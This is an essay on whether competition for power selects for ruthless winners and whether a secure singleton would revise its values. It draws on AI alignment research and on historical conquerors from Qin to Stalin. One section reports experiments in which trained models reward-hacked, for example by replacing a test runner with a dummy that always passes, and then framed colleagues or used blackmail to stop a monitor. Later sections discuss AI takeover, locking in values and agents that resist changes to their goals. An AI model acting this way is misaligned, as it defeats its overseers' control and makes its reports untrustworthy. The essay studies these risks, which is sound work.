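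Humans came to cooperate under particular conditions. Millidge lists roughly equal power, gains from trade, memory and reputation among them, and accepts that a singleton would remove the first. An AI with enough computing power might also not need simple rules, because it could work out each time whether betrayal would benefit it. So the process that made humans cooperative may not work on the contestants that matter most.

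### When AI models learn to cheat

It is hard to tell whether competition has changed a founder's values, but researchers can change an AI model's training and measure how far the effects spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues that began this research. They fine-tuned a model, training it further on a narrow set of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice and asserting that humans should be enslaved. This spread from narrow training to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

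When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model learned to write nearly the same code in both cases, so it probably generalised the bad intention that the undisclosed flaws implied.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, but that researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely. Part of the explanation may be that a general change is more efficient than a narrow one. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes research which found that a model can learn the bad behaviour without the wider effects, but that a general change of the same size fits the training examples better and is harder to disturb.

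The general disposition may also exist before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity that was common to four unrelated kinds of bad examples and already present in the model. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent.

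Competition is more likely to encourage cheating than deliberate sabotage of code. Developers often reward models for passing automatic tests, and some models learn to pass the tests without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking on the company's own coding tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users.

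Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which an honest solution would fail, and told it how it could cheat. By the end of training it cheated almost every time. They then scored its misconduct on ten measures, including whether it would frame a colleague for an offence or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run, which was clearly higher than for models that had not learned to cheat.

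Saying in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the difference. The model still cheated, but its score on the other tests stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. This method, called inoculation prompting, changes what the model learns from cheating.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, which is higher, and therefore worse, than without the documents. Part of that increase was present before it learned to cheat.

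Other attempts to reproduce the effect have had weaker results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models that regularly learned to cheat but did not consistently misbehave elsewhere. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5 percent of trials on three other tests. In a second run with the same set-up, the model framed the colleague in 39 percent of trials. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in these experiments.

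Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that cheating learned in training led to almost no broader misconduct. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks that allowed many kinds of cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But on six tests of broader misconduct both models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test that it had also failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, possibly because the tricks were so varied. Both models can still become broadly misaligned, as they do after fine-tuning on bad examples.

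In the terms used for races, the models that learned only tricks had adapted, while those that went on to sabotage and blackmail had changed more deeply. Even the second group may not have harm as an end in itself, because a model can behave badly in many situations without having a lasting goal. Still, these experiments show that tactics learned under pressure don't always remain just tactics. They also go further than El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, which tested each model only on the kind of task it had trained for.

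A race could make this problem worse if hurried developers leave more flaws in their tests and so reward more cheating. But the remedy, inoculation prompting, adds only a sentence or two to a prompt, so a careful company can adopt it without falling behind.

### What a race acts on and what it leaves alone

A race can filter contestants by a trait only if the trait affects what they do, or the resources they use doing it, before somebody wins. Such traits include scruples about means, concern for bystanders, willingness to spend time on reflection, care over successors, and impatience. A philanthropist who treats the sick today has less to invest than one who makes them wait until after victory, so a race could favour altruists who are able to let people suffer for the sake of a larger plan.

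A contestant's plans for the world after winning have no such effect if the contestant is patient and keeps them secret. The race then favours neither cruel nor kind aims, so the winner's aims will be roughly those of a random contestant among the ones willing to race that way. This weakens the objection, since ruthless conduct on the way to power is poor evidence of a ruthless purpose. It also means that the race can't be relied on to stop a sadist from winning.

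The race could select for final aims if other people could observe them. Investors, allies and regulators might then refuse to help a contestant whose plans for the world they disliked, and good aims would become an advantage. So far they have to rely mostly on what contestants say about themselves, which can be misleading. The model that Jose and Stastny trained on artificial documents, for example, gave all the answers they had hoped for and then behaved worse than the models that had not been trained on them.

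## Could a secure winner revise the values it won with?

A race may favour contestants who lie when lying helps and who never stop to ask whether their plans are right. But a winner without rivals has less to gain from deception and can take as long as it likes to think. If winners use that freedom to reconsider their values, the values that the race favoured will not last, and the objection's sixth step fails.

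### Plans for reflection after victory

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), quoted in *What is existential security*, divides humanity's future into three phases. People first make themselves safe from catastrophes that could ruin their prospects, then spend a long time working out what is worth aiming at, which Ord calls the long reflection, and only then act on the answer. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that this might involve ten billion people debating for 10,000 years or longer. He compares this, for a civilisation that may last billions of years, to the few minutes a person should at the very least spend choosing a career. AI systems would supply arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless simply to tell an AI to find out what is right and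 do it.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) leaves more of the work to an AI. The AI would predict what people would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*), then act on the wishes that converge. Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list message that the idealised people could even replace the procedure.

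Both plans include everybody, so the winner of a race would have to choose to give the losers a say. A more optimistic view holds that this choice isn't needed, because careful thinkers end up with the same ethics wherever they start, and a dictator who reflected for long enough would too. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), but found that a surprising number of their draft readers held it.

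All these hopes require security to come first, reflection second and irreversible decisions last. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the objection that nobody could remove nearly all risk without making irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and the enhancement of minds, the same decisions the reflection is meant to inform. The economist Robin Hanson calls the long reflection "spectacularly bad" in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). The order is especially doubtful after a race, because a new winner will probably still fear a theft, a coup or a new weapon, and it will build surveillance and enforcement to protect itself before it feels safe enough to reflect.

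### Would a ruler who has everything become generous?

One argument for optimism needs no reflection at all. People tire of personal luxuries faster than they tire of helping others, so a rich enough ruler should spend mostly on others. Suppose the ruler's satisfaction is

ln x + ay,

where x is spending on the ruler's own comfort, y is spending on other people, and a is small. Another dollar of comfort adds 1/x and another dollar for others adds a. The ruler therefore spends on comfort until x reaches 1/a, and gives away the rest. If 1/a is $100 million, a ruler with $50 million gives nothing, and one with $1 trillion gives away 99.99 percent.

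Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that abundance will probably raise the share of resources people spend altruistically. But some selfish or pointless wants don't fade either. A ruler might want more galaxies as collector's items, or more shrines. If we add a term bz to the formula to represent spending on shrines, and b is even slightly larger than a, every dollar left over after comfort goes to shrines and other people get nothing. A founder who got ahead partly by loving growth for its own sake already has a want of this kind.

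Today's billionaires give away little of their income, which is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away around $50 billion of it, or 6 percent. But billionaires still have rivals to outspend, so their giving is only weak evidence about a ruler without rivals.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

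In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If somebody altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve, so it has good reason to prevent the change. Bostrom argues on the same basis that a rational agent resists changes to its goals. Neither argument depends on the agent having rivals, so both apply just as strongly after it wins, when it also has better means of protecting its goals.

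The argument has an important exception. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Someone may want to help the poor, believe that this is best, and carry on even if something else turned out to be better. Or someone may want to do whatever is best, and help the poor only because that seems best. Philosophers call the second motive wanting the good *de dicto*. An agent with this motive has no reason to resist correction, since correction helps it get what it wants. So a secure winner would probably revise its values if it already wanted them corrected, and would otherwise probably defend them.

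Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people don't want such correction. For example, even if you believed that after countless years of reflection you would no longer put your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

The race may also have removed the contestants who would want to revise their values. Suppose that half of the contestants start out open-minded about their goals, and that the time they spend on doubt divides their odds by 1.2 in each round. After ten rounds, open-minded contestants hold only 14 percent of the power. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a related point about relying on our descendants' wisdom. If careful and modest altruists end up in control, most of the bad futures have already been averted, so relying on later reflection helps least in the futures where it is most needed.

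A good reply is that contestants can postpone reflection as easily as spending. A company could race now and resolve to reflect on its values later, without slowing down. The race would then remove only those who insist on reflecting first. But the company would have to keep that resolution through years of hiring and promoting people, and training models, for other qualities, and outsiders can't tell a sincere resolution from an excuse.

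### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

Even a winner who reflects sincerely might end up with terrible values. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against convergence even if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that hold whatever anybody thinks. Superintelligent advisers might discover these facts, but most people might find them alien. People might then believe them without caring, or avoid learning them because they foresee the obligations that would follow.

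If there are no such facts, each person starts from their own intuitions and follows their own rules about which arguments count, how much inconsistency to tolerate, and how far to depart from where they began. Their starting values therefore influence how they evaluate those same values. Two people could remove every factual and logical error and still disagree. For example, they could both become utilitarians but disagree about which experiences are most valuable. If ethics contains ten independent open questions, and two people have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each, they agree on all ten only about 11 percent of the time.

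Present agreement is a poor guide to where people's values will end up. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but mostly because they help with many other goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but we can't infer from this where they will be after a hundred miles.

MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 percent. These figures are not estimates of the chance of convergence. He and Moorhouse place more hope in compromise among people with different values, which a single ruler would have little need to offer.

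Their standard is also very demanding, because they ask whether people would reach something close to the best possible future. A reader worried about a ruthless winner may be content with much less. If a ruler persecutes a minority because of a false belief about it, reflection could lead the ruler to stop, even if it never produced agreement on the finer points of ethics. Reflection is less likely to change a ruler who knows the facts and enjoys the cruelty.

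### How AI could hold values fixed

Until now, rulers who wanted their values to last have had to rely on mortal and unreliable successors. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI could change this, and MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a singleton wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and puts that AI in charge of police and military systems that also obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident destroys them all. Whenever the working systems have learned and changed, it reloads an original copy to check that they still apply the constitution in the same way. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution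 means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

The scheme requires developers to reliably give an AI a precise goal, which they can't yet do. Copies protect against accidents but not against a mistake in the original, since every copy would contain it. If the constitution has no amendment procedure, the checks will reject improvements as readily as errors.

However, the scheme does not favour bad values, and the values it locks in can include a procedure for changing them. A thoughtful winner could use the same scheme to guarantee a long reflection, with protection for dissenters and a ban on irreversible steps.

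A winner doesn't need the finished machinery on the first day. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for only ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the risk of losing power is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance of never losing power is then

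0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …,

which comes to about 81 percent. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, the government would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or some 10,000 years, and would eventually fall. So everything depends on whether each period of security makes the next one safer. A government that prevents rebellion may still fall to something it failed to foresee, though MacAskill argues that such surprises will become rarer as technology matures. Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but little comfort to anyone living under the regime.

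### If a person wins

MacAskill expects people who seize the world to be more sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian (ready to manipulate others) and psychopathic than most. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, agrees that such people are more likely to try to seize power. But he adds that they often behave badly to achieve other goals, and that a world leader with highly advanced technology would have less reason to mistreat anyone and so might act more morally once in control.

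Readers of a forum copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* challenged the idea that cruelty is mostly a means. One pointed out that past conquerors had practical reasons to be kind to some people, because they needed soldiers, officials and workers. Victory with AI removes those reasons for kindness as well as the reasons for cruelty. The same reader doubted that a ruler's needs would ever be met, since people count more things as basic needs as they get richer. Another replied that most human desires beyond the physical are about other people, so even a selfish ruler would want some around. This suggests that some people would survive, but not that they would be treated well, since a ruler who wants people to cower would also keep them alive.

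Psychologists have long debated whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like. Some of the most famous evidence for change has not held up. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students who played guards mistreated students who played prisoners, but archival research later showed that the experimenters had coached the guards. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky et al., 2006) found that people who had just recalled having power were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a large replication project, repeated one of that paper's experiments and did not find the effect.

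Bendahan and colleagues (2015) provide better evidence in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, because their participants divided real money. Leaders with more followers, or more freedom to decide, more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Honest people initially made fewer such choices, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. By contrast, Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found that power made people who cared about others' needs more responsible and the rest more selfish. These were short experiments with tiny stakes, in conditions very different from ruling the world. Their results differ on how power affects good people, but none suggests that power makes selfish people generous.

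A ruler also has to hear that something is wrong. If ten independent advisers each have a 30 percent chance of noticing a moral mistake and mentioning it, the ruler has a 97 percent chance of hearing about it. If the ruler chose them for loyalty, and each has only a 3 percent chance of speaking up, the ruler's chance of hearing about it falls to 26 percent. Ten AI advisers that are copies of one model would probably notice or miss the same things, so they might be no better than one. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to choose AI advisers as politicians choose human ones, to help carry out their views rather than criticize them.

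Technology could make this much worse. A ruler could design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime, which would leave no dissent to suppress. MacAskill also imagines people editing their own minds, such as a zealot who makes their faith immune to evidence. A ruler could also remove their own taste for cruelty this way, but only if they wanted to lose it.

### If an institution wins

An institution's values are easier to revise than one person's because its members change. Its constitution can also require open debate, fixed terms and regular review, which a dictator would avoid. These advantages hold only if the institution doesn't choose or design its new members to agree with the old ones.

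The Mormon Church shows how deeply such a change can go. Moorhouse and MacAskill recall that polygamy was one of the church's defining practices until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of polygamy. What seems to have begun as adaptation to pressure became sincere belief within a few generations. A singleton would have no outside government to push it this way. The case also counts against the hope that values revert once pressure ends, since people who have come to believe in a change do not want to undo it.

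### If an AI wins

Omohundro's argument applies best to an AI, since an AI could inspect, copy and restore its own goals more precisely than any person or institution can. Whether it would want to revise those goals depends on which ones its developers managed to give it.

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argues that today's models are kinder and more patient than most people because developers reward them for it. But an AI that seizes power is not a typical AI, and Davidson shows how this could reverse the comparison. In his example, the goodness of values is scored on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because little is known about them. If only agents below −2 would seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

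Davidson points out that seizing power may have less to do with bad values than with unwillingness to accept limits. An AI might take over because training failed to make it obedient, even though that training made it fairly kind. He also thinks an AI is less likely than a human to be vengeful or sadistic.

Davidson's optimism depends on how developers train future models. He expects much of their training to consist of automated tasks that reward steady progress, good use of resources and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives would be poorly prepared for a long reflection, because it would have learned to treat open-ended doubt as a waste of time. Developers in a race have good reason to train for these qualities. Yudkowsky's design avoids the problem by making the AI's goal depend on what people would want after reflection, but a company would have to specify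 that goal correctly before its AI took power.

### Competition inside the singleton

A singleton ends competition between powers, but its agencies, companies and AI systems still compete for budgets, promotion and computing power. Suppose that agencies that exaggerate threats start with 10 percent of the budget, and that exaggeration makes their funding grow 2 percent a year faster than everyone else's. They would have 45 percent of the budget after a century and 85 percent after two. This could happen without the rulers becoming more fearful or more ruthless. But if the rulers rely on these agencies for information, or choose successors from them, the selection also affects the rulers' values.

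Bostrom answers that a singleton sets the terms of any competition inside it. It could audit the agencies or reward those whose warnings prove accurate, and no outside rival would take advantage of the resources this used. But it would first have to notice the problem. A stored copy of the original AI would help with that, because it would not have drifted with the rest of the government.

That remedy holds the government to its original values, but if those came from a ruthless race, they may be the ones that most need to change. Moral progress has often depended on open argument, in which ideas compete. A singleton that permits open argument can learn from it, but ideas can also prevail because they are catchy or because they discourage people from questioning them. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that some might be almost impossible to abandon once adopted. Forbidding open argument would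 avoid that danger, but the singleton would then keep whatever values it had when it won.

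## Did the ruthlessness of past conquerors outlast their victories?

No ruler has ever governed the whole world, but many have destroyed their closest rivals and then had to decide how to treat the people they conquered. Their conduct is the closest we have to direct evidence of how a ruthless winner behaves once it no longer needs to be ruthless. This evidence is hard to interpret because a conqueror can become milder without caring more about other people.

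### Why a secure ruler may stop plundering

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why most subjects of Feng Yuxiang, a warlord in 1920s China, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Feng taxed them heavily year after year, while the bandits robbed a place once and left. Olson argued that a bandit who settles down gains from whatever his victims produce later.

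Suppose a village grows 100 sacks of grain a year if nobody taxes it, and one sack less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 50 percent brings in the most, 25 sacks out of a harvest of 50. A roving bandit who takes a whole untaxed harvest gets 100 sacks, but the villagers then have nothing to plant and he gets no more. If a settled bandit has a 10 percent chance of losing the village each year, he can expect ten years of taxes, or 250 sacks. If the chance is 50 percent, he can expect only 50 sacks and does better by taking everything now. Plunder brings in more than taxation once the yearly chance of losing control is above 25 percent.

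The settled bandit also has a reason to spend money on public goods such as roads and order. In Olson's example, a ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income will keep spending until the last dollar raises that income by only three dollars. Further spending would still benefit the country, but the ruler's share of the gain would no longer cover the expense.

*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka et al., 2021) tests the argument on the FDLR, an armed group in eastern Congo whose founders included soldiers and militiamen responsible for the Rwandan genocide of 1994. By 2009 the group controlled a district about the size of Rhode Island. It collected about $500 a year in poll tax from each village there, six times what it took by pillage, and ran courts in 94 percent of the villages. Then 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove it into a nearby forest. It could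 no longer tax the villages, and its pillaging of them rose by 350 percent, while its pillaging elsewhere did not change. Henn and colleagues looked for signs that the attacks were retaliation and found none. Apparently the group had shown restraint because it expected to keep taxing the villages, and years of orderly government had not given its members much concern for the villagers.

Olson's argument predicts that a secure ruler will limit taxes, not that he will be kind. In the example above, the secure ruler still takes as much as he can get from the village over time, and the villagers keep 25 sacks where they could have had 100. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A ruling majority would take less, because its members also earn income in the market. If the last dollar of tax lowers national income by three dollars, an autocrat who receives a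 third of that income loses one dollar for the dollar he collects, and breaks even. A majority that takes the same third in tax and earns another third in the market loses two dollars for the dollar it collects.

Economists have questioned even Olson's limited comfort. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) show that a ruler who taxes for his own ends can leave people worse off than bandits or anarchy would, because he provides the public goods that raise revenue and then taxes away more than the gain. According to *When is a State Predatory?* (1999), a ruler with a large stake in the country may be more predatory if he expects to rule for a long time, because economic development tends to shift political power to other people and he has more to lose from that.

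### Five conquests

For more than a century before its final victory, the Chinese state of Qin organised its society for war. Soldiers rose in rank by the number of enemy heads they took, and households answered for their neighbours' crimes. Between 230 and 221 BCE its king conquered the six other major states and took the title of First Emperor. He gave China a common script and measures, but he kept his harsh methods and conscripted huge numbers of labourers for walls, roads and his own tomb. Revolts broke out the year after he died, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BCE.

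The Han dynasty that replaced Qin was milder. It lowered the tax on land, and in 167 BCE Emperor Wen abolished punishment by mutilation, though the floggings he substituted often killed. The Han statesman Jia Yi argued that Qin fell because it kept ruling by the methods it had used to conquer, and this became the standard explanation. Most of this story comes from writers who served the Han and had good reason to make Qin look bad. In 1975 archaeologists found Qin legal texts in an official's grave, and their graded fines look more bureaucratic than savage. Early Han law also copied much of Qin's. So the contrast between the dynasties was probably smaller than the Han made it look, and part of what Qin had built for war became a normal part of Chinese government. Qin's harshness ended mainly because its subjects could still overthrow it.

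Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BCE, is the best-known conqueror to have repented. Around 260 BCE he conquered Kalinga, on the east coast. In an edict carved on rocks across the empire, he reported that 100,000 people had been killed and 150,000 deported, expressed remorse, and urged his descendants to give up conquest by arms. He promoted *dhamma*, a code of tolerance and restraint. As far as anyone knows, he fought no more wars of conquest in the almost thirty years that followed, although kingdoms in the far south were still independent.

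Ashoka's inscriptions are public statements about himself, so they are better evidence of his policy than of his feelings. He did not give Kalinga back, and he kept the death penalty. In the edict that expresses his remorse, he also reminded the forest peoples that he could still punish them, and he left the passage about remorse out of the edicts he put up in Kalinga. Buddhist legends describe him as a monster before his conversion, but Buddhist writers had a reason to exaggerate the change. The historian Romila Thapar reads *dhamma* partly as a way to hold together an empire of many peoples and religions. Still, he passed up wars he could probably have won, and that is better evidence of a change of values than anything the other conquerors here did.

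Augustus seems to have changed only his methods after he won. In 43 BCE, when he was still known as Octavian, he and two allies posted lists of Roman citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward. The ancient historian Appian put the victims at about 300 senators and 2,000 men of the next rank. Octavian defeated his last rival, Mark Antony, at Actium in 31 BCE and then ruled for more than forty years without another purge on that scale. He pardoned former enemies and let the Senate keep its honours. The philosopher Seneca, writing two generations later, refused to call this mercy and thought Augustus's cruelty had worn itself out. In *The Roman Revolution* (1939), the historian Ronald Syme saw the same man before and after Actium. After Actium, most of the people who might have resisted him were dead, and the rest grew used to peace. His armies went on conquering abroad. He also kept the powers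 that the killing had won him, so Rome's safety depended on the character of his successors, who soon included Caligula and Nero.

The Mongols make a useful comparison because one conquest produced several states. Around 1220, Chinggis Khan's armies destroyed cities across Central Asia and eastern Iran. According to Chinese sources, some Mongols wanted to turn the farmland of north China into pasture, but the official Yelü Chucai dissuaded Chinggis's son Ögedei by calculating how much tax the farmers could pay. In Iran, Ghazan, a great-grandson of the man who had sacked Baghdad, took the throne in 1295. His vizier, Rashid al-Din, reports that Ghazan told his commanders he would gladly join them in robbing the peasants if they could tell him where next year's food would come from. This is Olson's argument, and Ghazan did not present it as kindness. He fixed tax rates and converted to Islam,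 but he also invaded Syria.

The Golden Horde, which ruled the steppe north of the Black Sea, softened less than the Mongols in Iran and China. It took tribute from the Russian princes and sent armies when they resisted. Historians usually explain the difference by where the conquerors lived. Those in Iran and China depended on farmers and existing bureaucracies, whereas the Horde could remain nomadic and had less need to govern its Russian subjects directly.

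The Bolsheviks did roughly the reverse of what Augustus did. They won the Russian civil war with mass executions and armed seizures of grain. In 1921, after peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin replaced the seizures with a fixed tax and let peasants sell what was left. So the regime became milder when it was weak. At the end of the decade, when Stalin no longer faced organised opposition, he forced the peasants into collective farms, and at least five million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. In 1937 and 1938 the police shot about 680,000 people.

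Historians disagree about how much of this came from ideology, from Stalin himself, or from fear of another war. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, report broad agreement that Stalin used the purges to concentrate power and was not responding to a serious threat of defection. They add that fear of the Western powers had earlier kept Trotsky and other dissidents from opposing him when they might have succeeded. The blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples to Olson's treatment of a settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser. A ruler who wants to remake society can be most dangerous when he feels secure, because he is then free to do it. Repression eased when Stalin died in 1953. His successors released more than a million prisoners within months, and Khrushchev denounced the terror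 in 1956, though the party kept its monopoly of power.

### Regimes that win by violence

Historians know these five cases well because they are dramatic, so they are not a representative sample. Levitsky and Way went through all 355 autocracies since 1900 and found twenty born of social revolution, which they define as a violent overthrow from below that also transforms the state and society. Of these, 71 percent lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19 percent of the others. That implies a yearly risk of collapse of about 1 percent for revolutionary regimes and 5 percent for the rest. The difference remained after they controlled for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime.

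In their explanation, new revolutionary governments, while still weak, recklessly attack powerful interests at home and abroad. Civil or foreign war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions. War destroyed some of the regimes, including the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. In those that survived, it left a united leadership, a strong and loyal army and police, and no independent organisations that could challenge the regime. Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022) quotes Way's summary that "reckless behavior in creating enemies" led to very strong authoritarian institutions.

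Revolutionaries could also compromise early to avoid a war. Bolivia's did, and their regime fell after twelve years. Levitsky and Way argue that such governments are less stable on average because they never build the tools that war forces other revolutionary governments to build. If they are right, selection continues after victory and removes some of the winners who soften. This happens only because somebody can overthrow them, so a singleton could soften at much less risk.

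A reviewer of Levitsky and Way's book, in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), doubts that violent struggle fully explains why regimes last. Only six of the twenty regimes fully developed all three sources of strength, and five of those were plainly communist, with Angola a borderline case. Levitsky and Way also excluded thirteen regimes as foreign-controlled, including East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where communists built much the same institutions without a revolution. A disciplined ruling party may therefore matter as much as violent struggle. In any case, the study measures how long regimes last, and a regime's conduct can change while it stays in power. China's Communist Party has held power since 1949, through both the famine of the Great Leap Forward and decades of rapidly rising incomes.

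Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) comes closer to measuring conduct. She compared what followed different endings to 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007. War returned after 22 percent of negotiated settlements (5 of 23), 17 percent of government victories (8 of 48) and 6 percent of rebel victories (2 of 33). She also tracked each country's Polity score, which runs from −10 for complete autocracy to 10 for full democracy. Scores fell by one or two points in the decades after government victories, but after rebel victories they rose by more than one point in ten years and more than two in twenty. After negotiated settlements, scores rose by nearly five points at first, but after twenty years they were almost six points lower than when the war began.

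Toft suggests that rebels can win only if they organise well and gain popular support, because they start without an army, a treasury or foreign recognition. She also suggests that good organisation and popular support help them govern later. Her example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels took power in 1986. They gave leading posts to members of other parties, absorbed enemy soldiers into their army and set up elected village councils. But Museveni restricted other parties until 2005 and resisted limits on his time in office, and he was still president when Toft wrote. If Toft is right, some violent contests favour traits that people would want in a ruler.

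The numbers are small, though, and two more relapses would have doubled the relapse rate after rebel victories. Rebels also tended to win in the most autocratic countries, which had an average score of −5.1 when the war began. Countries that start near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise than to fall, and a gain of two or three points leaves these countries well within the autocratic range.

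A national score can also hide who is treated mildly. *Control, Coercion, and Cooptation* (Liu 2022) studies Zimbabwe, where the party of the victorious rebels has governed since 1980. Such winners rely on their wartime ties in areas that supported them, send loyal officials to oversee development where their ties are weak, and use force in their rivals' old strongholds. *Coercive Legacies* (Liu 2024) adds that they return to wartime methods when their dominance is challenged. Ex-rebels govern almost a quarter of sub-Saharan Africa, so it is common for ruthlessness to survive in this way, held in reserve.

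The winners' aims before victory also seem to matter. UCHRI's *When the Rebels Win*, a research summary from a humanities institute at the University of California, argues that rebel leaders build their organisations around an inclusive or self-serving vision of life after victory. This vision affects whom they recruit and how they train them, and so how they rule. On this account, values persist after victory whether they are inclusive or self-serving, and a movement with generous aims can carry them through a war.

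But "rebel victory" covers very different events. Wedgwood Young and Florea (2025), in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*, point out that the defeated side may or may not remain a threat, that foreign powers may have contributed much to the victory, and that the rebels may themselves be divided. Estimates of the share of civil wars that end in rebel victory range from a tenth to a third, depending on the definition. They cite Philip Martin's argument that serious threats push victorious rebels to share leadership more widely, because the rebels need their commanders to stay loyal.

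### War between states and cooperation within them

Over a longer period, war may even have made large societies more cooperative. *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie, Edward Turner and Sergey Gavrilets, 2013) simulates this process. It divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares and gives each farming square its own small state. States can acquire institutions that help strangers cooperate, such as bureaucracies and religions with a common morality. These institutions take resources to maintain and tend to break down, but states with more of them are better at conquering their neighbours, and conquered states may adopt them. War grows more intense as horse-based military technology spreads from the steppe.

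The simulation ran from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE and accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states actually appeared. That is an impressive fit for such a simple model, but other processes that began near the steppe could have produced a similar pattern, and the researchers already knew the history they were trying to explain.

In Bostrom's argument for a singleton, competition between countries disadvantages a country that protects good lives at the expense of output. In this model, competition between states favours cooperation inside them. Both can be true, since cooperation helps a state to fight and leisure does not. The model therefore counts against the idea that contests for power reward only ruthlessness. But the same cooperation can serve terrible ends, as it did in the Mongol armies, which were among the best organised in the world.

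The model also gives a reason to worry about what happens when the fighting stops, because its cooperative institutions tend to break down and last only where war keeps selecting for them. Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian, described a similar decline in real dynasties. In his account, desert tribes conquer a rich country because their members are loyal to each other, but within three or four generations their descendants grow used to luxury, lose that loyalty and fall to the next tribe. A singleton's rulers could decline in the same way, with no rival to replace them.

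### How a singleton would differ

All the conquerors above still had rivals beyond their borders, which gave them reasons to be harsh, since they had to raise armies and look out for traitors. But threats can also bring people together, as Martin suggests of rebels and as happened in the wartime alliance that founded the United Nations. Olson, too, traces shared power to a balance of forces. After the English civil wars no group could defeat all the others, so in 1689 they settled for a parliament, independent judges and a Bill of Rights. A singleton has no rivals, so it is more likely to stop the kind of killing that Octavian did on his way to power, but less likely to give up any of its own power.

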